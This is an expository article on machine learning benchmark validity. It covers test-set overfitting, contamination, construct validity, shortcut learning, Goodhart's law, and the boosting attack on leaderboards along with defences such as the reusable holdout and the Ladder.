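# Statistical Test-Set Overfitting and Construct-Level Benchmark Failure

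## What a benchmark score is taken to show

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models and offer as evidence of progress on some task. A benchmark score directly shows only what share of the dataset's examples a model answered correctly. People usually take it as evidence that the model would do about as well on further examples of the same kind, and therefore that it has some capability, such as recognising objects or fixing software. The capability that a benchmark's makers want to measure is called its construct, a term from psychological testing.

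These two inferences can fail separately. In test-set overfitting, a model scores well because its developers fitted it to the particular test examples, or picked it from among many models because it happened to do well on them, and it then does worse on new examples. In a construct failure, the model's accuracy holds up on new examples of the same kind, but gains in accuracy come without matching gains in the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers often call both problems "overfitting", although testing on new examples of the same kind can detect only the first.

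### Test sets and population accuracy

The modern benchmark owes much to a funding problem at DARPA, the American defence research agency. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that DARPA had paid for decades of grand promises about machine vision and translation, but its staff could not tell whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which everyone worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and the organisers measured performance on data held back from the models.

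MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is about the simplest benchmark still in use. A model must name the digit in each image, from zero to nine. Developers build the model using a training set, which they may use however they like, and a separate test set is reserved for scoring. A public leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, the share of test images they name correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

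Nobody needs a machine to read those 10,000 digits, since people have already labelled them. The interest lies in digits that nobody has labelled yet. The test images came from some larger population of possible images, through a particular procedure for collecting and labelling them; that population, together with the procedure, is the source distribution. A model's population accuracy is the accuracy it would have on unlimited new examples from there. For a model f and n test examples with inputs xᵢ and correct labels yᵢ:

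test accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

population accuracy = P(f(X) = Y)

Here 1[…] is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and (X, Y) is a new random draw from the source distribution. Test accuracy estimates the population accuracy. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out in its chapter "Generalization" that nobody can calculate this figure exactly, because nobody knows the distribution's precise form or has an endless supply of examples.

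Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for trusting a benchmark score as an estimate of population accuracy. The test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, there must be enough of them, and the models must be independent of them. If a model has population accuracy p, its score on n examples typically differs from p by roughly √(p(1 − p)/n) by chance. For the best MNIST models, that is about four mistakes either way, so 13 mistakes against 17 is weak evidence that one model is better.

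Researchers routinely break the independence condition. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021), the textbook procedure is to tune a model on a separate validation set and compute the test accuracy once, at the end, but in practice developers download a dataset with a fixed split and use the same test set repeatedly. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. That count doesn't include the runs behind each paper.

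Suppose twenty teams submit models that all have a population accuracy of 90%, and the test set holds 1,000 examples. Each score will typically differ from 90% by about one percentage point. If the models err independently, the top score on the leaderboard will on average be about 91.8%. Now suppose other teams copy the winner's design, try twenty variations and again keep the best. Some of what they copy helped only by chance on this test set, and these chance gains can build up over many rounds. This is adaptive overfitting, in which earlier scores on a test set influence the design of later models tested on it.

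Test examples can also leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of evaluation failures across machine learning, describes this problem in CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart to CIFAR-10. A tenth of its test images had duplicates in the training set, and removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by up to 14% in relative terms.

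### Learning problems and tasks

Even if test accuracy is a good estimate of population accuracy, what it shows about a capability is still an open question. Liao and colleagues distinguish a learning problem from a task. A learning problem is completely defined by a dataset of inputs and outputs plus a metric, regardless of what the pictures or sentences mean. A task is an abstract goal, such as image classification, which people state in words and which need not have a single true definition. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both stand in for image classification, though MNIST consists of digits and CIFAR-10 of things like frogs, trucks and ships. Liao and colleagues define a benchmark as a learning problem that someone frames as an indicator of progress on a task. This framing can be mistaken because it adds a claim about something outside the learning problem's own data.

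The Visual Question Answering dataset pairs pictures with questions about them. On questions that begin "Do you see a...", a program that always answers "yes", ignoring both the picture and the rest of the question, reaches 87% accuracy. If the same people wrote more questions in the same way, the program should do about as well on those too, so its population accuracy is high even though it can't see. A feature that predicts the label within a dataset for reasons unrelated to the construct, as the opening words of these questions do, is called a dataset artifact. When researchers corrected the imbalance between "yes" and "no" in the test set, the accuracy of trained models on yes/no questions fell by up to 12%.

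The metric can be at fault as well as the data. Most machine translation researchers would prefer human ratings, but these are slow and expensive to collect, so they often use BLEU, an automatic score. Liao and colleagues note cases where human rankings of translation systems contradict the BLEU ordering. A system could therefore score higher without overfitting the test set, even on any number of new sentences, and still translate worse.

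Liao and colleagues borrow two terms from the theory of evaluation to classify such problems. Internal validity concerns what happens within a single learning problem, and external validity concerns the link between a learning problem and the broader task. Test-set overfitting is a failure of internal validity, as are several faults that do not involve overfitting. In recommender systems, for instance, a carefully tuned version of an old method, matrix factorisation, beat all the newer methods reported as improvements over it. The new methods had looked good because their developers compared them with a badly tuned baseline.

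External validity is harder to check because a task has no test set of its own. Liao and colleagues examine it through what they call transfer, which is whether models that improve on one learning problem also improve on another meant for the same task. Progress may carry over fully, not at all, or for a while before leveling off.

### Construct validity

Transfer between datasets is good but slightly indirect evidence about a capability. Two sets of questions about pictures might both come from people who like to ask about things they can see, and a program that always answers "yes" would then do well on both. The benchmark's users want to know whether the score supports claims about the capability itself. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and extraversion, which they also cannot observe directly, and they call the degree to which a test supports such claims construct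 validity. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, uses sudoku as an example. If speed at the puzzle does not reflect what people mean by intelligence, then a sudoku race has poor construct validity as a test of intelligence, however accurately the organisers time it.

Writers disagree about how the two kinds of validity fit together. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat construct validity as the broad category that includes the others. On their account, a score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurements of a set of models F, A is the assumptions, and I is the inference they imply. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions. Internal validity supports inferences from the test score to population accuracy. External validity, in their narrower sense, extends these to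 other relevant datasets and metrics. Content validity extends them to the task, and requires that the learning problem, the data and the metric represent the task properly. Liao and colleagues' "external validity" roughly covers the last two.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats the kinds of validity as separate questions about a single claim rather than grouping them all under construct validity. For the claim that a model which solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can reason, content validity concerns whether the problems cover enough of what reasoning involves, and criterion validity concerns whether success on them predicts success on other measures of reasoning. The difference from Freiesleben and Zezulka is largely one of classification. In both accounts, success on other datasets supports a claim about a capability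 but does not settle it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the benchmark. The same scores can support one claim but not another. If every model loses ten points on a second dataset but the models keep their order, the original scores were a poor guide to how often a model would be right elsewhere but a good guide to which model was better. *Compass and certificate*, a blog post from the Stanford AIMS Lab, calls such a benchmark "a bad thermometer and a good compass". So a drop in accuracy on new data does not by itself establish a construct failure, in the sense of a gain without substance, because the higher-scoring model may still be better at what people care about.

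### Why both failures go by the name of overfitting

The word "overfitting" has long been used loosely. It originally meant that a model fits its training data much better than it fits anything else. *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them* (Langford, 2015), a post from 2005, already extends the term to brittle measures, bad statistics and the choices of the humans in the loop. The abstract *What is overfitting?* (2021) lists adaptive, benign, tempered, catastrophic and sequential overfitting among recent coinages, and says it is often unclear which basic concept they refer to.

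Ben Recht, a computer scientist whose group rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks, distinguishes three kinds of overfitting. Statistical overfitting is the error that comes with any finite test set, even one that nobody has misused. Adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test set too often, and a new sample from the same distribution would reveal it. Contextual overfitting occurs when the new data differ in some way from the developers' training data. The division in the University of Washington slides is similar, except that the first kind is the older idea that error is higher on test data than on training data.

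Recht's contextual overfitting is the closest of the three kinds to construct failure, but the two are different. A model that reads X-rays well in one hospital may do worse in another because the machines are different. That is contextual overfitting even if the benchmark measured the right skill for the original hospital. The program that always answers "yes" is a construct failure even on the original data, where it would keep scoring 87%.

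Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, adds to the confusion. It is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target. Hardt's essay lists the standard complaints against benchmarks, moving within a few lines from Goodhart's law to researchers who overfit to benchmarks and then to models that exploit data artifacts. In each case, people tried to raise a score and it rose more than what it was meant to measure, so a reader who sees only the leaderboard can't tell the cases apart.

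Mismatches between a benchmark score and the capability it is taken to show can arise at different times. Liao and colleagues observe that misalignments between a dataset and its task are usually "baked into" the benchmark when it is built, and that all later work on it inherits them. The surplus of "yes" answers, for example, was present at release, before developers began competing on the score. A mismatch of this kind may stay the same size for years. Another kind grows as developers optimise the score, because they find ways to raise it that improve the capability less and less.

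Some invented figures may help. Say that a model scores 70 when a benchmark appears, with 15 of those points due to an artifact, and that some years later the best model scores 90. If the artifact still accounts for 15 points, the benchmark flattered every model from the beginning, but the gain of 20 is real. If the artifact now accounts for 30, only 5 of the 20 points reflect better capability, and the score has become less informative under pressure. Only this growing mismatch is Goodharting in the strict sense. (Real scores do not split so neatly, and Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms.)

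Goodhart's law is about a measure that loses information it once had. If ordinary training picks up an artifact from the outset, in every model, then the score was a poor measure before anybody competed on it, and competition did not cause the problem. Training is itself optimisation, so one could argue that a model which learns the artifact on its first run has already Goodharted the benchmark. This argument has some merit for a single model in isolation, but it does not show that the score was ever a better measure.

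To show Goodharting in the strict sense, one needs benchmark scores and an independent measure of the capability for successive generations of models, and the link between the two has to weaken as optimization pressure continues. Adaptive overfitting always produces a growing mismatch, because earlier scores influence later models. The mismatch from a construct failure can stay constant or grow, and a comparison at one date is not enough to tell which.

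## Why a fresh test set cannot reveal a construct failure

A fresh test set, made up of examples that developers have not seen but from the same source as the original, can reveal test-set overfitting but not a construct failure. These are two separate parts of the gap between a score and a capability.

Let s be a model's score on the old test set, p its population accuracy and c its level on the construct, all as percentages. Then:

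s − c = (s − p) + (p − c)

Call s − p the overfitting gap and p − c the construct gap. Suppose a model scores 91%, has a population accuracy of 88% and really has the capability at a level of 70%. The score is 21 points too high, 3 of them from the overfitting gap and 18 from the construct gap. (The overfitting gap also contains some plain luck.)

A fresh test set estimates p. Nobody could have fitted a model to it, so the new score, s′, differs from p only by chance, and s − s′ estimates the overfitting gap. The construct gap is present in both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

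(s − c) − (s′ − c) = s − s′

In the example, the fresh score comes out near 88%, which exposes the 3-point fault. With 10,000 fresh items, chance typically moves an 88% score by only about 0.3 points, so the researcher would measure that fault quite precisely but learn nothing about the 18-point one.

Testing two successive models on a fresh test set shows how much p rose from one to the next, but not whether c rose with it or the construct gap widened.

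### When the construct has no percentage

The equation assumes that c and p share a scale, which is natural for some constructs. For example, if the capability is reading handwritten digits on envelopes, c can be the share of such digits that the model reads correctly.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations to particular tasks and other abilities. In the theory of human abilities he uses as an example, reasoning is a weighted mix of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and is expected to accompany good working memory. A language model with superb reasoning scores but very poor working memory would fit this network badly, and no single accuracy figure would show this.

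Statistical estimates of a capability do not give a percentage either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis that extracts capabilities from a large collection of benchmark results, strictly distinguishes the results from the capabilities. A common tool for extracting capabilities, the latent factor model, explains many scores by a few unobserved quantities. The zero point and unit of these quantities are conventions, so subtracting one and a half standard deviations of "reasoning" from 88% is meaningless.

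In these cases p − c is undefined. We can still ask whether a model with higher population accuracy has more of the capability, but fresh scores are not enough to determine this either. A more general argument shows why without using p − c.

### Same scores, different constructs

Suppose a fresh test set has n independent items and the model gets K of them right. Then K follows the binomial distribution:

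Pr(K = k) = (n choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The model and the source distribution together determine p, and the formula does not include the construct. Fresh scores therefore have the same distribution in any two situations that share a model and a source distribution but differ in the construct, even if the benchmark measures what it should in only one of them.

A statistical test that raises an alarm at certain scores will do so equally often whether or not there is a construct failure. If it catches the failure 95% of the time, it also raises an alarm 95% of the time when nothing is wrong. A larger sample narrows the estimate of p but does not make the two situations easier to distinguish.

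In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to rely on position.

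Suppose one person publishes this dataset as a test of recognising shapes, and another publishes it as a test of locating objects. The network, pictures and scores are the same, but only the second person's claim about the network is true. More pictures from the same source can't show who is right, since the two benchmarks differ only in what people say they measure.

The same problem arises when the construct is fixed and the models differ. Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules solve the star and moon task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. Three models that each followed one of these rules perfectly would have the same score and give the same answer for every picture from the source.

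Epidemic forecasting has a version of this problem. In a standard epidemic model, early infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. Early case counts can't distinguish such pairs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows two pairs that fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

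They also found the effect in full-sized networks. They trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences in ordinary accuracy were of little or no use for predicting which copies would do better on pixelated photographs, so a fresh set of ordinary photographs would have been little help in choosing among them.

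### A worked example

A benchmark might contain a cue that gives away the answer on 60% of its items, such as a particular word in the question or a habit of the people who wrote the answer options.

Model 1 ignores the cue. It truly solves 70% of the items, with or without the cue, and scores 70%. Model 2 has the same skill but also follows the cue wherever there is one. It gets all the cued items right and 70% of the others:

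0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 70% = 88%

Population accuracy is 18 points higher for Model 2 than for Model 1, but the capability is no higher, which is a construct failure. Model 3 solves 88% of the items without using the cue.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source, fresh items | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Only the fresh items with the cue | 70% | 100% | 88% |
| Only the fresh items without the cue | 70% | 70% | 88% |
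| Cue removed from every item | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| Cue always misleading where it appears | 70% | 28% | 88% |

The fresh set correctly confirms Model 2's 88%, because that is its population accuracy. The overall score therefore can't distinguish it from Model 3. When the cue is removed, Model 2's accuracy falls to 70%. If the cue instead always points to a wrong answer, Model 2 gets every item with the cue wrong and 70% of the remaining 40% right, so its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 70%, or 28%.

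Model 2 could solve 70% of the items if it ignored the cue, so the 88% score overstates its skill and the 28% score understates it. Testing with a misleading cue measures whether the model follows the cue when it conflicts with the right answer. Removing the cue gives a better estimate of what the model can do without it.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on models that control robots from spoken or written instructions and camera images, formalises this kind of test. Let T be the task in the instruction and Z an irrelevant visual cue. In the training data, the cue carries information about the task, written I(T; Z) > 0. An ordinary test keeps the training pairings of task and cue, while a crossed test breaks them up. Alongside the success rate, the paper reports a "shortcut rate", the share of all crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue.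 Measured the same way, Model 2 has a shortcut rate of 60% with the misleading cue and a success rate of 28%, and the other 12% of trials are ordinary mistakes.

### What other uses of fresh items can show

The indistinguishability argument applies to overall scores, and the table shows a way around it. A researcher who knows about the cue can use it to sort the fresh items into two groups without altering them. Model 2 scores 100% on one group and 70% on the other, while Model 3 scores 88% on both. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of comparison a stratified evaluation.

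Sorting test items by whether they contain the cue has two weaknesses. The items with the cue might be easier for other reasons, in which case a model that doesn't use the cue would also do better on them. And in some datasets every item contains the cue, which leaves no items for comparison. In the star and moon pictures, for example, position always predicts the answer.

Both weaknesses are reasons to change the test items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing items, usually so that the right answer changed. In one example, the task is to decide whether a sentence about two dogs is true of a pair of photographs, and the edit changes "two" to "three". These edits keep most of the wording, including any accidental cues, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat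 its old answer. Across ten language datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

Another option is to keep the items and judge the answers by a better criterion. If a benchmark's labels come from hurried annotators, specialists can grade the models' answers to the same fresh items. The score of a model that has learned the annotators' habits will then drop relative to that of a model that has learned the subject.

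Each of these methods uses someone's knowledge of the construct, which the overall score does not include. A researcher who sorts by a cue has already decided that the cue should not matter, and she had to know or guess which cue to look for.

For this reason, a good result on such a test is weaker evidence than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues say their edited items have only "negative predictive power", meaning the items can show that a model lacks the intended ability but cannot confirm that a model has it. Model 3 has passed a test for one cue but may still depend on another that nobody has noticed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model may do well on data from outside its training distribution by accident, then fail unexpectedly later.

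The reason a model learned the wrong rule also matters. In the worked example, the cue raises accuracy by 18 points, so any training procedure that rewards accuracy alone will favor Model 2 over Model 1. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and retraining the model would probably reproduce it. They call the problem with the 50 image classifiers underspecification. Many rules gave the same accuracy, and the random seed helped determine which one training found. A bad result for one of those classifiers is therefore weak evidence about another.

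### When the new examples do not quite match

So far the new examples have come from exactly the original source. In practice it is very hard to arrange this, because a source distribution includes the annotators, their instructions and pay, and whatever a search engine returned at the time. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two image benchmarks as faithfully as they could, and they split the resulting change in score into three gaps. They work with error rates, which reverses the signs. In accuracies, with p′ for the model's population accuracy on the new source, the split is:

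s − s′ = (s − p) + (p − p′) + (p′ − s′)

- **Adaptivity gap**, s − p: how far the old score exceeds the old population accuracy. This is the overfitting gap from before.
- **Distribution gap**, p − p′: how much harder the new source is for this model than the old one.
- **Generalization gap**, p′ − s′: the luck of the draw in the new test set.

Luck can't explain the drops of more than ten points that Recht and colleagues saw on ImageNet, because with 10,000 new images a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one point either way. The adaptivity and distribution gaps are harder to separate, since nobody knows p. Recht and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this for a single model.

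If the people who rebuild the benchmark in the cue example happen to include the cue on only 40% of the new items instead of 60%, Model 2 scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. It loses 6 points without any overfitting. The drop accidentally exposes a little of the construct gap, but someone who saw only the two totals might well report that developers had overfitted the old test set.

The opposite mistake, missing real overfitting, is also possible. If overfitting adds 3 points to a model's score on the original test and the new items happen to be 3 points easier for it, its two scores will be the same.

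Such differences between sources can be large. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate photographs, varying only how they selected photographs based on annotators' agreement that each one showed its class. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one new set and 2.1 points higher on another. The adaptivity gap is the same in both comparisons because it depends only on the old test set, so nearly all of the 14-point spread must come from the distribution gap.

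Even deliberate matching can go wrong, as *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads each time. They match the rigged coins on that record, but another ten flips would show that they are fair. Similarly, some candidate photographs get high agreement from ten annotators partly by luck, and are harder to recognise than the old photographs they supposedly match. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of the ImageNet drop to this effect, but could not divide the remainder between overfitting and other differences in the source, again because p is unknown.

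Testing many models helps somewhat, because if reuse of a test set causes overfitting, later models should have larger adaptivity gaps, and gains on the old test set should shrink on the new one. Recht and colleagues did not find this, which is fairly good evidence against overfitting that grows over time. As they acknowledge, overfitting could still cause a roughly constant drop in every model's score on the new set. To test for that, a benchmark's makers would have to split their data at random into two test sets and leave one unused for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserved set for either benchmark.

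### Whether construct failure is just distribution shift

A benchmark with fewer giveaways can expose part of a construct failure, which suggests that the failure may be only a distribution shift, a difference between the examples in the benchmark and the examples people care about. This is true whenever the construct equals accuracy on some other population. In the cue example, c is the model's accuracy on items without the cue, so the construct gap p − c has the same form as the distribution gap p − p′, with the population of interest in place of the rebuilt source. In a case from Geirhos and colleagues, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them has a construct gap equal to the accuracy it loses on a population where cows also stand on beaches.

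Testing a model on a different population still requires someone to choose that population, and the choice is a claim about the construct. Photographs of cows on beaches are a fair test of recognising cows. White noise would also be a distribution shift for a model trained on photographs, but as Geirhos and colleagues note, it has no right answer, so failing on it doesn't show that the model can't recognise cows.

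Wrong labels are less naturally described as a distribution shift. Suppose that annotators label every husky as a wolf. A model that copies them will score higher than one that can tell the two apart. If Y is the benchmark's label and Y* the correct one, population accuracy is Pr(f(X) = Y) while the construct is Pr(f(X) = Y*), over the same photographs X. One could still call this a shift, since the source distribution includes the labelling procedure and a better procedure would define a different source. The name is mostly a choice of words, but the remedy is different. Somebody would have to correct the labels, because more varied photographs would not help if the same annotators labelled them.

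A benchmark's metric can be wrong even when its labels are right. The ImageNet competition let a model name five classes for each photograph and counted the answer as correct if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a model that is shown a miniature schnauzer and guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. It gets full marks, although four of its guesses are absurd. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from one dataset to others as mainly a matter for experiment, and the step from datasets to the task itself as mainly a matter for conceptual argument. The schnauzer example concerns the second step, because the same five guesses would get full marks on schnauzer photographs from any other source until somebody decided that a good answer should not include absurd guesses.

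## Raising a leaderboard score with random guesses

An attacker can climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the task. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe one way to do this, which they call the boosting attack. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, notes each score, and combines the better sheets by majority vote. The combined sheet does well on the test set but no better than chance on fresh items, so its whole advantage is test-set overfitting.

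Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no items and the organisers hide the answers. The attacker needs three steps:

1. Fill in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item, and submit them all.
2. Reverse every answer on any sheet that scores below 50%. A sheet that scored 49.4% would score 50.6% in reverse, so there is no need to submit it again.
3. For each item, give the answer that most of the 400 sheets now give.

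The resulting sheet scores about 56%. In their original version, Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. The majority vote of the roughly 200 remaining sheets scores about 54.5%.

### Why the majority vote works

On a test of n items, the score of a random sheet has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point when n is 10,000. After the reversals, every sheet scores at least half. Its average excess over half is the average distance of a normally distributed quantity from its mean, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations:

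√(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn)

For 10,000 items this is 0.4 percentage points, so each sheet now has a 50.4% chance of being right on any given item. If k sheets vote on an item, the number of correct votes has a mean of k/2 + k/√(2πn) and a standard deviation of about √k/2. The mean is therefore above the k/2 needed for a majority by this many standard deviations:

(k/√(2πn)) ÷ (√k/2) = √(2k/(πn))

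The combined score is then about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With k = 400 and n = 10,000, that is Φ(0.16), or 56.3%.

On each item, the right answer gets an average of 1.6 votes more than the 200 it needs, while chance typically moves the count by 10 votes either way. A lead this small decides only a small share of the items, but with 10,000 items that is enough to raise the score. More sheets raise it further, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of sheets and the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. The calculation treats the votes on an item as independent, which is reasonable because the attacker filled in each sheet separately and decided whether to reverse it based only on its own score.

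On a new item, the 400 sheets would hold 400 new random guesses, and their majority vote is no more likely to be right than a single guess, so the attacker's population accuracy is 50%.

Simply picking the best of the random sheets gains much less than combining them, as these approximate figures for 10,000 items show:

| Random sheets | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Either one on fresh items |
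|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard like those of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. They generated 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them for the public scores. The attacker's public score improved rapidly with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, would not have helped much, because the attack works with any scores that are accurate to about 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items.

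An analysis that looks sound can unintentionally have the same effect as submitting random guesses. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated data with 10,000 variables and labels unrelated to any of them. Their simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that showed the same correlation in the held-out data, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier's accuracy on the held-out data was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

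### Fixed and adaptive choices of model

The usual statistical guarantee for a test set applies to models that people choose without seeing any scores. If they fix k models in advance, the probability that at least one score differs from its population accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 items and 400 models, all the scores are within 2.2 percentage points of the models' true accuracy with 95% probability. For a million models the margin is only 3.0 points, because it is roughly proportional to √((log k)/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of items.

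The attacker's final sheet scores 6.3 points above its population accuracy, well outside that margin, even though it is only the 401st submission. The guarantee doesn't cover it because the attacker chose it using the earlier scores. With different test items, other sheets would have scored below half, and the attacker would have reversed those instead. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns of reversals, and a valid guarantee has to cover the final sheet each one produces. Replacing k with 2⁴⁰⁰ in the formula gives a margin of 11.9 points.

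More generally, the error margin for adaptively chosen models grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set, and the boosting attack can produce errors of this order. To keep the error constant, the organisers of a leaderboard that reports exact scores would have to enlarge the test set in proportion to the number of submissions. If the models were fixed in advance, the test set would only have to grow with the logarithm of that number.

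### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both defences limit what developers can learn about the test set. The simplest way is to add random noise to every score. With enough noise, an attacker can hardly tell a sheet that scored 50.4% from one that scored 49.6%. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with suitable noise, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to roughly √k instead of k, though the noise makes scores less precise.

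The reusable holdout does better when developers rarely overfit their own training data. Developers can use the training set freely, but can consult the held-out set only through an algorithm that compares a model's accuracy on the two sets. If the two figures are close, the algorithm returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy figures. In the experiment with random labels, this procedure kept the analyst from overfitting the held-out data.

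The theory behind the procedure comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If no single test item has much influence on the feedback, a developer can't fit a model closely to the test set. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives a rule of thumb that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out items.

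Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder specifically for leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. The organisers choose a margin, say one percentage point, and the Ladder then handles each submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's score on the hidden test set.
2. If that score beats the published record by more than the margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
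3. Otherwise it returns the old record and does not reveal the submission's own score.

With a margin of one point, the record can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. This allows far fewer possible sequences of feedback than scoring every submission would, and so fewer models that developers could build in response. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test examples, the published record stays within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best population accuracy among the submissions, no matter how developers choose them.

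The Ladder withholds most of the information that the boosting attack needs. Among 400 random sheets, only six or seven on average would set a new record even without a margin, so the attacker learns almost nothing about the rest. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin using a rough significance test. Under an attack adapted to the Ladder, this version's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of k random sheets. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed.

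According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs about a million test items to guarantee an error of 0.01, because its error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the test-set size. The paper also describes how an attacker can get around a Ladder that keeps a separate record for each account by opening a new account for every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that needs no extra accounts. Whenever the record jumps, the attacker keeps the variable that caused the jump. In a simulation with scrambled outcomes, all ten variables chosen this way matched the leaderboard data by chance. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds noise to the Ladder and improves the error bound from n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), where n is the test-set size. This is still slower than the n^(−1/2) rate for models fixed in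 advance.

### Why ordinary research overfits less

Most benchmarks have no such protection, and researchers have evaluated models on some of them thousands of times. Yet new test sets for popular image benchmarks have revealed little adaptive overfitting, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports little evidence of it in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Researchers have proposed several reasons why overfitting in practice is so much milder than the worst case.

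Blum and Hardt suggest that developers behave rather like the Ladder. If they only check whether a new model is well above the previous best, and otherwise ignore its score, they "effectively simulate our algorithm". The boosting attack instead relies on hundreds of score differences too small for a sensible developer to care about. Their suggestion is plausible, but nobody enforces this habit, and developers who tune a model by keeping every gain of a tenth of a point behave more like the attacker.

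Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer evidence for another explanation, that models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of photographs. If the models had erred independently, the figure would have been 62%. If one model's score isn't inflated by luck, a near-copy's can't be inflated by much, because both get nearly the same items right. Testing a thousand similar models is therefore less likely to produce a score inflated by luck than testing a thousand different ones. Any two random answer sheets, by contrast, agree on only about half of the items.

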